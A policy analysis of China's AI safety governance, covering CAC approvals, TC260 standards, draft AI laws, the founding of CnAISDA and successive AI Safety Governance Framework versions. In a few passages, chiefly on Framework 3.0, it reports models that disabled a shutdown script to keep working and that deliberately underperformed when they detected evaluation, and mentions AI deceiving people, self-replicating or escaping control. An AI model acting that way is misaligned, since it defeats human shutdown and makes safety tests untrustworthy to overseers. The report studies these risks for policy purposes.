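McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) explain that generative AI providers face two filing duties, one for certain algorithms and one for generative AI models. Providers covered by Article 17 must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. In practice, the filing works as an approval. By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly "received approval" to offer their services to the public. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

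The tests that the measures leave unspecified are in Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a document from TC260, the standards committee under the CAC. The February 2024 version listed 31 risks for providers to test for. Eight were breaches of "core socialist values", nine were forms of discrimination, and the other 14 concerned commercial wrongdoing, people's legal rights and unreliable answers. About a quarter of the risks therefore concern political content security, or just over half if discrimination is included.

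That document's general provisions did cover catastrophic risk, telling providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 left these dangers off the list of 31, so a company could pass without testing for any of them. The CAC's own checks had a similar emphasis, concentrating on whether models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, according to Singer and Sheehan.

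Enforcement has concerned everyday harms. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai office announced penalties for several AI services, some of which had skipped the assessment. One website had cloned a user's voice without consent, and others had let users generate pornography or instructions for exposing private information. Three companies had put their services back online without approval after officials ordered them to stop. Geopolitechs (2025) called these penalties the first publicly disclosed case of a Chinese regulator formally penalising domestic AI companies under the measures and the deepfake rules.

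The assessment has also affected what large companies do. In April 2025 Alibaba and a standards institute under the industry ministry published a detailed account of Alibaba's safety work, including its training data, its filters and its attempts to break its own models. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, found that this work was mostly compliance with Chinese regulations and standards, and that the account did not discuss catastrophic risks. Concordia wants companies to do more about such risks, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. Even so, one would expect this from a company whose approvals do not depend on addressing those risks.

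### The AI Law in the legislative plans

A general AI Law could cover risks that the measures leave out. On 31 May 2023, a few weeks before the final measures appeared, the State Council published a legislative plan that included preparing a draft of such a law, as Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) reported. The 2024 plan also included the draft law, but in the 2025 plan the State Council replaced it with a vaguer promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI".

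Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the change did not make the law any less urgent. She pointed out that the government often takes bills off its annual plans and enacts them later, and that the new wording left room for several laws on data, algorithms and particular uses of AI. Singer and Sheehan argue that China delayed the law as part of its push for development. Both explanations could be right, since a government in no hurry to restrict AI has good reason to prefer narrower laws.

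The 2026 plan was slightly more encouraging. In May the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but the 14 bills it intended to submit to the legislature did not include an AI law, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan also called for supporting laws on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, and the security of networks and supply chains, but not on severe risks from advanced models.

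Officials have repeated the promise several times since then. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, did so later in May, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). NDTV reported that in August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Research comes before drafting, so Sun promised less than the State Council had. He was also speaking to a foreign audience, and preparing a law helps China present itself as a responsible power whether or not the legislature ever passes it.

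The planning commission held a press conference on 3 November 2026 about the new five-year plan. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, and that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

Meanwhile, the legislature has added AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The revised law, in force since 1 January 2026, supports basic AI research and provides for better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. These commitments are general, but they have a higher legal rank than the 2023 measures, and a ministry that wanted to regulate dangerous capabilities could cite them.

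### The scholars' drafts

While officials waited, legal scholars drafted their own versions of the AI Law. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, released the first in August 2023, led by Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law. The team proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of activities for which a company would need a government permit before developing or releasing a system. Activities outside the list would need only a filing.

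Several clauses come close to the Beijing researchers' concerns. Article 43 would have an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, report every year on each foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many uses). Articles 25 and 50 would require human control of AI even when it operates autonomously. In a Stanford collection (Webster and Zhou, *Forum*), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took these clauses as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risks. He also noted that the drafters left a large gap by not explaining how anyone would decide what belonged on the negative list. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether a highly capable model would need a permit.

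Little public evidence connects the researchers to the draft. Concordia AI's documented role began after Zhou Hui's team had written the text, when it led the English translation and commented on the draft for foreign readers. The drafters could have borrowed from the researchers' published work, but they could equally have borrowed from Europe. Jason Zhou himself compared the approach to the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, defended the proposal on commercial grounds, arguing that consumer distrust was limiting the industry's growth and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

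The academy's team published a second version in April 2024 and a third in March 2025. The third kept permits for high-risk uses and added protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified security assessments. It would also require the government to review its AI rules and to change or abolish any that hinder innovation or compromise safety. According to Concordia's newsletter, the third version otherwise did little to develop the earlier proposals on safety.

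Zhang Linghan led a rival draft, which appeared in March 2024. According to the Global Times, the drafters came from seven universities and research institutes, and all had experience of legislative work. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases. The draft also has special rules for "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). Zhang had earlier titled an analysis of the 2023 measures "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Given that priority, she may still accept strict duties for a few systems, but she is unlikely to start from a fear of catastrophe.

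Scholars were still producing drafts of the AI Law in late 2026. Caixin tagged its November report with a "Zhejiang University version" of the law, which suggests that at least one more university had written one.

Publishing a draft law does not guarantee influence. Scholars usually offer two or three drafts before China passes an important law, and some feed directly into the official text while others are not used. A government office asked scholars at the same academy to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled for years, and little of their draft appears in the law that took effect in 2021. If the AI Law takes as long, Article 43 of the 2023 draft may be just as outdated by the time the law takes effect.

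Proposals from people closer to power mostly address other issues. In March 2025 Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other deputies to the legislature asked for more investment and finance for the industry and for an AI law with four levels of risk, from prohibited practices down to low-risk systems. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* recommends sector rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. For the next three to five years, it suggests prioritizing data, liability, intellectual property and firmer legal backing for algorithm registration and security assessments.

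### Whether standards can do the work of a law

China may be able to legally require companies to test for frontier risks without passing a new statute. Article 17 requires an assessment, and TC260 decides what companies test. The committee could add a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons or tries to escape human oversight, and a company that wanted the CAC's approval would then have to run it. TC260 also works with technical experts, and the Beijing researchers have more standing among them than among law professors. The safety framework that TC260 has published and revised since 2024 already describes loss of control, but guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 mention only "operational loss of control".

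This is a serious reply, because the content tests became binding in practice by the same route. But as far as the public record shows, TC260 has not yet moved catastrophic risk from its general texts into the tests that decide approvals. Concordia wrote in its April 2025 newsletter that, apart from the framework, Chinese regulations and standards contained little about how AI might add to biological risks.

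Even with a much stricter test, a standard attached to Article 17 could not cover a model that a laboratory is still developing or using internally. The negative list in the academy's draft could cover such a model, because it would require a permit before development began. The authority to require that permit would have to come from the AI Law or a new regulation.

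## The contest to become China's AI safety institute, 2024–2025

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that checks whether companies' advanced models could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The institutes allowed both countries to test models without first passing a general AI law. Some Chinese researchers soon wanted an institute of their own. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role during 2024, and in February 2025 it went to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network centred on Tsinghua University.

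The researchers wanted an institution and got one, which makes this their clearest apparent success. But CnAISDA does not test models, and testing was a main job of the British and American institutes.

### The bids of 2024

China attended the summits at which foreign governments developed the idea of AI safety institutes. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) that a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to Bletchley Park and that China signed the summit's declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments that did not include China promised to build a network of AI safety institutes.

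In June 2024 BAAI held a panel of Chinese and Western speakers on AI safety at its yearly conference. Comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, led several of the Chinese panellists to express enthusiasm for a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might create one. The same month, Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network".

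In July the party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify the risks, but some observers took the call as a hint that leaders would welcome an institute. That month a group launched in Shanghai under a name much like the one Zeng would soon use in Beijing. Over the following months rumours spread about who would lead a national body and what form it would take, and websites appeared claiming to represent it.

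Zeng made the most visible bid. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, he showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Beijing-AISI, which he heads, launched the same month. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, which he signed as Beijing-AISI's director on 19 September, Zeng (2024) called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and asked governments to plan ahead for "potential catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI.

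Foreign institutes looking for a Chinese partner had no obvious one at this point. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, searched public sources for government-linked bodies that did similar work, and recommended five as counterparts. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models, TC260 wrote standards, and BAAI and Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua were best suited to international cooperation. Beijing-AISI, about a month old, was not among the five. Since the work was already spread over several institutions, a network was an easier solution than a new agency, and all of the five except TC260 later joined CnAISDA.

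In November 2024 the foreign institutes held the first meeting of their network in San Francisco. The network had ten members, including Kenya and Singapore but not China, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina reported several private guesses about why China was not a member. Chinese ministries might have been slow to agree, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then not being invited. In any of these cases, the government had a reason to want a counterpart institute even if it did not fear advanced AI.

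### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA became public in early February 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its English-language website had many broken links, and the summit's list of side events described it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Xue chaired its launch on 11 February. I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that he linked the association to Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and said it would represent China in talks with other institutes. Andrew Yao spoke, as did a vice president of CAICT and the head of an industry ministry laboratory. Tegmark also spoke, eight months after the BAAI panel.

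Fu Ying presented CnAISDA at another event in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that its founders had government support. The association has eight members:

| Member | Type | Relevant work or people |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Yao, Xue and Fu; supplies CnAISDA's address and telephone number |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Led by Yao; helped to organise the launch |
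| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Conferences, model testing, dialogues with foreign scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests for severe risks, including help with weapons |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng's employer |
| Peking University | University | Huang Tiejun's university |
| CAICT | Industry ministry think tank | Model testing, company safety commitments |
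| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industry ministry think tank | Supports industry associations |

CCID is the surprising member, because it had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or speak for industrial development among the members concerned with safety. They also think that setting up a network let the party avoid choosing one winner among the competing institutions. That is true of the formal membership, but in practice Tsinghua won, because it supplies the network's contact details, its professors led the launch, and Yao also runs one of the other members.

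### What became of Zeng's bid

CnAISDA's founders left out both Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai group with the similar name, but they included Zeng himself. The Institute of Automation, where he is a professor, is a member. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the three Carnegie authors published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, names him among the leaders listed on CnAISDA's website.

CnAISDA's Chinese name also exactly matched the one on the UN slide Zeng had shown five months earlier. It translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He may have coined the name, or he may have been announcing a plan that others were already negotiating. A website with the same Chinese name, first archived in September 2024, named no people or organisations, so it doesn't show which. Either way, Zeng knew the name well before the public did, which is good evidence that he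 had access and weaker evidence that he shaped the result.

His institute, Beijing-AISI, remained a city body. Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, describes it as a "new type" of research institution supervised by Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Its tasks are to build a framework for AI safety and governance, and to connect research with companies' self-regulation and the government's guidance and oversight. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the municipality, which has the status of a province, and think it tests Chinese models. Its budget does not appear to be public.

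The city's support has some value because Moonshot AI and other important developers have their headquarters in Beijing. But the bureau that supervises the institute is responsible for the city's industry, so it has an interest in the growth of local AI companies as well as in AI safety. The institute's stated tasks are also closer to research and advice than to enforcement.

The city has funded or endorsed other safety bodies. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* describes the city's "Collaborative Innovation Matrix", a group of organisations for AI safety governance. One of them is a laboratory for "superalignment", which means keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human intentions. The Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners, and Zeng is its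 director. In March 2026 the city also opened a Data & AI Security Testing Center (Beijing municipal government, *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated*, 2026). If that centre takes on the testing that local officials need, Zeng's institute may be left mainly with research and international work.

Zeng has kept up his own foreign contacts. According to Liu Chao Lab (2025), he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched another network, AIR Net, in 2025. The two are also listed first among the contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. So losing the national role did not shut Zeng out of diplomacy, and foreign governments still have more than one way to talk to Chinese safety researchers.

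### The Carnegie study's two verdicts

Most of what outsiders know about this contest comes from a study that Singer, Elmgren and Guest published in June 2025, four months after the launch. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media items and party documents. The contest took place largely in private, so interviews were probably the only way to learn about it, but readers cannot check them. Any interviewees from the winning group would also have had reason to describe the outcome as an achievement. The Carnegie Endowment, which published the study, works with some of the people in it, and in July 2025 it held a workshop with Concordia AI and two Tsinghua institutes.

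According to the paper, CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. The paper identified no staff, research team or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself, while the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English, which is odd for an organisation that hopes to guide Chinese companies.

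They also note that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one, and suggest that this may show an effort to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese order matches official language, but the English order is less reliable evidence, because an organisation that had chosen it carefully would probably have used it more consistently. I-AIIG's English report of the launch put "Development" first in its headline and in Xue's remarks, then reversed the order in the last paragraph. More than a year later, I-AIIG (2026) was still writing "China AI Development & Safety Association".

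The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris is better evidence of what its founders wanted. They asked governments to ensure they could stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. They also wanted scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" that AI systems must never cross. The English version calls for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", while the Chinese version calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds. The difference is small, but companies would need a threshold to know when they had to act.

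Singer and colleagues traced the government's support mainly to diplomacy, but they also called CnAISDA a "significant victory" for people who had long warned about catastrophic AI risks.

Good evidence supports the first verdict. The founders launched CnAISDA at a foreign summit, in English, three months after other countries' institutes had met without China. The association did nothing that would slow down a Chinese developer, and the government could have had all this for very little money.

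The second verdict rests partly on the content of the Paris document. France and India had announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have done the same and still asked to be included. CnAISDA's founders chose to include catastrophic and existential risk, which suggests that the researchers had a real say in its message. The timing also suggests they had influence, since Chinese panellists wanted an institute in June 2024, before any official had publicly supported one.

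The verdicts are compatible if the researchers won status. They gained an officially approved platform, while the government got representatives whom foreign scientists already respected. Yao and Xue had signed warnings alongside leading Western researchers, so they were more credible abroad than officials would have been.

But the study also suggests that the group may be influencing China's leaders, citing an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI at which Xi spoke of unprecedented risks. Zheng Nanning, the scholar who briefed the Politburo, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a CnAISDA member. The group could have reached leaders in other ways, but the session is not evidence that it did.

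### The test in Shanghai

The authors proposed to judge CnAISDA's domestic influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai the following month, and by whether concrete commitments followed.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the fullest account of the conference, though Concordia organised events there and helped write one of the documents the account describes. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened the conference. He said that humans should always control AI and that the risks were attracting wide attention. Concordia found the speech very similar to his one the year before, and noted that the government had not published his full remarks. On the first part of the test, leaders had maintained their interest but not visibly increased it.

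CnAISDA did better in the programme, where it organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first main WAIC session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yao, Xue, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for purposes involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning mattered more than another from Yao would have, because CAICT tests models and helps to write standards.

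The plenary also partly clarified who backs CnAISDA. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the planning commission, said that CnAISDA's members had established it "with the support of the government". Concordia believes that no official had publicly confirmed this before. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the commission might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance makes their guess more plausible. The commission's growing influence on AI policy could make it a useful sponsor for the researchers, but its main responsibility is economic growth.

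Yao and Hinton were also among a small group that met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, that week. Official summaries mention safety and global cooperation in general terms but don't specify which risks the group discussed. On the sidelines of the conference, Yao, Xue, Fu and Brian Tse signed a statement warning that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control.

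### What followed the Action Plan

The conference's main document was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 proposals. Several would be valuable if governments carried them out:

- shared platforms for safety testing, with countries accepting each other's results
- a global system for exchanging information about threats
- emergency response measures
- more investment in research on safety and on understanding how models work
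- safety guidelines for open-source communities

Concordia saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect. The organisers published it under WAIC's name instead of the central government's and named no ministry to carry it out. The plan also gave Chinese companies no new duties. It therefore did not meet the second part of the test, which requires concrete commitments by the state.

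Li's proposal for an international AI cooperation organisation made the most progress. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its headquarters are in Shanghai. Its founding agreement promises AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported, but it emphasises helping poorer countries gain access to AI. No major Western democracy joined, according to AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026).

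WAICO shows how the government treats an idea it prioritises. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement himself, and Xi praised the organisation at that year's conference. CnAISDA, by contrast, is a coalition of research institutions. In October 2025 the Carnegie researchers still found its relationship with the government ambiguous, even though Huo had confirmed official support.

Safety gained a government sponsor at the 2026 conference. The planning commission and other departments published an eight-part action plan for AI cooperation, according to a weekly bulletin from a state research centre for industrial cybersecurity. One part covers cooperation on safety governance, and the others include data, computing power, open-source software and training. Unlike the 2025 document, this plan was issued in the names of central ministries, but it is still a plan for cooperation with other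 countries.

### The companies' promises

The most specific result of the CnAISDA plenary was a new version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, had endorsed the first version in December 2024. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support frontier safety research (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). CAICT, which manages the industry alliance behind the commitments, asked them to report their progress by March 2025.

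The 2025 version added a promise to take part in international dialogue and widened the clause on frontier research to cover preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, without defining those risks. The five companies that joined, Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, are mostly known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity, so their joining adds little control over the most capable models.

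It is less clear whether DeepSeek stayed. Concordia describes the five as joining the original 17, but AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both could be right if CAICT kept the earlier names on its list and DeepSeek did not endorse the new text.

Foreign examples explain much of this. The commitments resemble those that companies made at the Seoul summit, and CAICT referred the signatories to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Concordia, one of the Beijing groups, also had a documented part in the preparation. Elmgren and Guest record that it and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks in March 2024, nine months before the first commitments. This is better evidence of influence than a committee seat, because it shows Concordia working on the same subject with the body that later wrote the commitments.

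The commitments have had little effect. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it signed, which put more emphasis than the Chinese ones on defining the level of risk at which a company must act. CAICT's website listed 43 common practices for carrying out the Chinese commitments, but Concordia found the descriptions too generic to show much about what any individual company did.

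Shanghai AI Laboratory went further at the same conference, where it and Concordia published a framework for managing severe risks. The framework set warning signs and red lines for dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report tested 18 models against them, and AI Frontiers noted that the laboratory used the British institute's testing software. CnAISDA lacks the staff to do this kind of work, but developers are free to ignore the laboratory's results.

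### CnAISDA in 2026

Carnegie's October 2025 paper found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It described CnAISDA as an engagement platform more than a supervision system. Nothing in the later public record suggests that CnAISDA has acquired staff or money.

CnAISDA has remained active in 2026. In March, its experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation that works on international agreements about extreme AI risks. In July, it organised an evening discussion at WAIC for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies and visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao said the three main dangers were misuse, loss of control over long periods,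 and the erosion of people's ability to think. He also described Tsinghua's work on automated testing of frontier models.

I-AIIG listed the same eight member institutions, which did not include Beijing-AISI, and still described CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue with foreign institutes. The participants discussed what role AI safety institutes should play, a question CnAISDA's founders had left open in Paris.

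Testing continues at the member institutions. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported that CAICT had invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety evaluations. Elmgren and Guest thought companies took part in CAICT's earlier tests largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps sell a product. A company that expects a bad score can decline to register.

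## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026

CnAISDA includes several of the best-known researchers but has no power over Chinese developers. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has fewer well-known members, but its tests help decide whether a company may launch a chatbot. Since 2024 TC260 has also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide that it updates every September. The Framework matches the researchers' concerns more closely than any other official Chinese document. The 2026 version mentions catastrophic risks, dangers to human survival and models that refuse to shut down.

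These ideas are much more prominent in the framework than in any rule that companies must obey. It is less clear whether the Beijing researchers put them in the framework, because public accounts of the drafting mostly mention large companies and the CAC's own institutes.

### A voluntary yardstick

TC260 released the first version of the framework on 9 September 2024. The committee wrote it to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from SESEC, a European standards office in China. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

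Version 1.0 sorted risks into "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in models, data and chips, and "application" risks, which come from the way people use AI. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, for the wider effects on society, including AI that escapes human control, and version 3.0 kept all three groups. TC260 also recommends technical and administrative responses in each version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model.

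Companies can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it may still affect how officials treat them. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators could use to measure companies, in a state television interview that appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He also thought companies that followed it would earn more trust from customers.

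TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes innovation and development "the first priority" in its opening principles. The same paragraph encourages work on shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. Regulators are supposed to tolerate new products and let companies try them in sandboxes, which are supervised trials where mistakes are allowed. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, version 3.0 also sets conditions under which companies in these trials can avoid liability.

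The framework may be aimed mainly at foreigners. TC260 publishes an official English translation, and the Chinese foreign ministry has used the document in diplomacy. Version 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026, when Xi was due in Washington later that month. The next day, reporters asked the ministry about warnings from American AI researchers, and its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited the new framework as evidence that China takes the risks seriously (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026).

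But TC260 would probably have released the document that week anyway. It published all three versions during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, pointed out that China could have launched version 2.0 at the UN General Assembly a week later, but used that meeting to promote a different AI initiative. They concluded that the framework was primarily for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The standards that followed version 1.0 support their view.

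### How the wording changed

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | A sudden "leap" in intelligence could come first; new principle on preventing loss of control | Some models have already refused to shut down; AI shows signs of improving itself |
| Weapons | AI could help malicious people reach nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | "Extremist groups and terrorists" could acquire it; developers should exclude sensitive training data | General call for norms on catastrophic risks |
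| Open models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to other products; criminals can train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |

Version 1.0 describes loss of control in the researchers' strong sense. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In version 2.0 the drafters added that a sudden and unexpectedly large jump in intelligence might come first. In an appendix quoted by Sheehan and Singer, they also proposed human control at "critical stages" of a system, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

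Version 3.0 describes much of this as already happening. The preface says AI is already showing a tendency to speed up its own progress by improving itself, and calls for vigilance because AI may outrun human foresight and control. A separate box describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue working, and others that deliberately did worse on tests when they recognised they were being evaluated. The drafters conclude that such behaviour could make human intervention fail and safety tests unreliable. This closely resembles the warning that Yao, Xue, Fu and Tse signed in Shanghai in July 2025.

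Some of the document's mentions of loss of control are less dramatic. The principle on preventing loss of control gives the uncontrolled behaviour of AI agents as its leading example. Agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks, such as changing files or sending messages, without a person directing each step. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in a much weaker sense than one that resists its operators. The principle ends with the call to keep AI always under human control. The drafters could have taken this from Xi's 2023 initiative without having in mind the committee that wrote the 2021 norms.

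The weapons passage in version 2.0 refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" has yet another meaning, that dangerous knowledge could spread to the wrong people. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model also gives it knowledge useful for weapons. The proposed remedy is for developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 covers all the kinds of disaster that American politicians worry about, along with many others.

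According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, but they found its remedy unsatisfying. It only asked for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. The drafters of version 3.0 explained the problem more clearly. Anyone who downloads an open model can weaken or remove its safety mechanisms, and its developer cannot send a repair to every copy. Before making this point, the drafters criticise closed models because one company sets the rules and outsiders can't easily check them. Closed American models are the main rivals of China's open ones, so the comparison also serves Chinese industry.

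The framework lists the researchers' fears alongside many concerns that are distinctly the government's own. Version 3.0 covers information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare", cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. It also classifies foreign export controls on chips as an inherent AI safety risk. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly 30 risks in version 2.0 and thought control of political content would remain the priority when officials turned them into rules.

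### Who wrote it

The lead on drafting the framework has changed with each version. TC260 led version 1.0 and gathered comments from the AI community. For version 2.0, the CAC credited the national computer emergency response centre with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which reprints the official notice, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, and describes the other participants only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies.

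Many other organisations contributed to the framework. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include China's most influential technical organisations close to government, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies behind version 3.0. None of these accounts mentions BAAI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing-AISI, Tsinghua or Concordia AI. Their formal role is therefore unclear, because the accounts name only a few of the contributors, and "leading research laboratories" and "universities" could easily include some of the five.

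BAAI could plausibly have influenced version 2.0 through the emergency response centre that organised the 2025 drafting, because the two had launched the CAC-side committee on AI security governance together. But that committee is large, and a working relationship with the relevant officials would not show who wrote any particular passage.

A similar TC260 document shows that the committee can draft AI safety guidance largely without the Beijing group. In January 2026 it circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI applications, whose preface lists 22 organisations "and others". The 22 include two large state banks, the data centres of several ministries, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and an AI research centre in Shanghai, but none of the five Beijing bodies. Tsinghua did help with TC260's ethics guidelines four months later, so the committee's choice of partners varies.

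The CAC's institutes also controlled much of the public explanation of version 3.0. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report, features staff from both named drafting bodies. Wang Zhiwei, of the data and technology centre, wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Neither talked about AI escaping human control. A Wang Zhiwei is also among the individual drafters of the January guide, probably the same person, since his centre is on the list.

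These officials may have chosen subjects to suit a general audience. But they would be responsible for carrying out much of the framework, and the work they described is ordinary cybersecurity with AI added.

### The commentary on human survival

A widely noticed sentence about version 2.0 comes from an expert commentary on the CAC's website. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the expert wrote that the new principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks threatening human survival and development. The expert also referred to a scenario of AI "breaking loose". Officials evidently found these ideas acceptable, since the CAC published the commentary.

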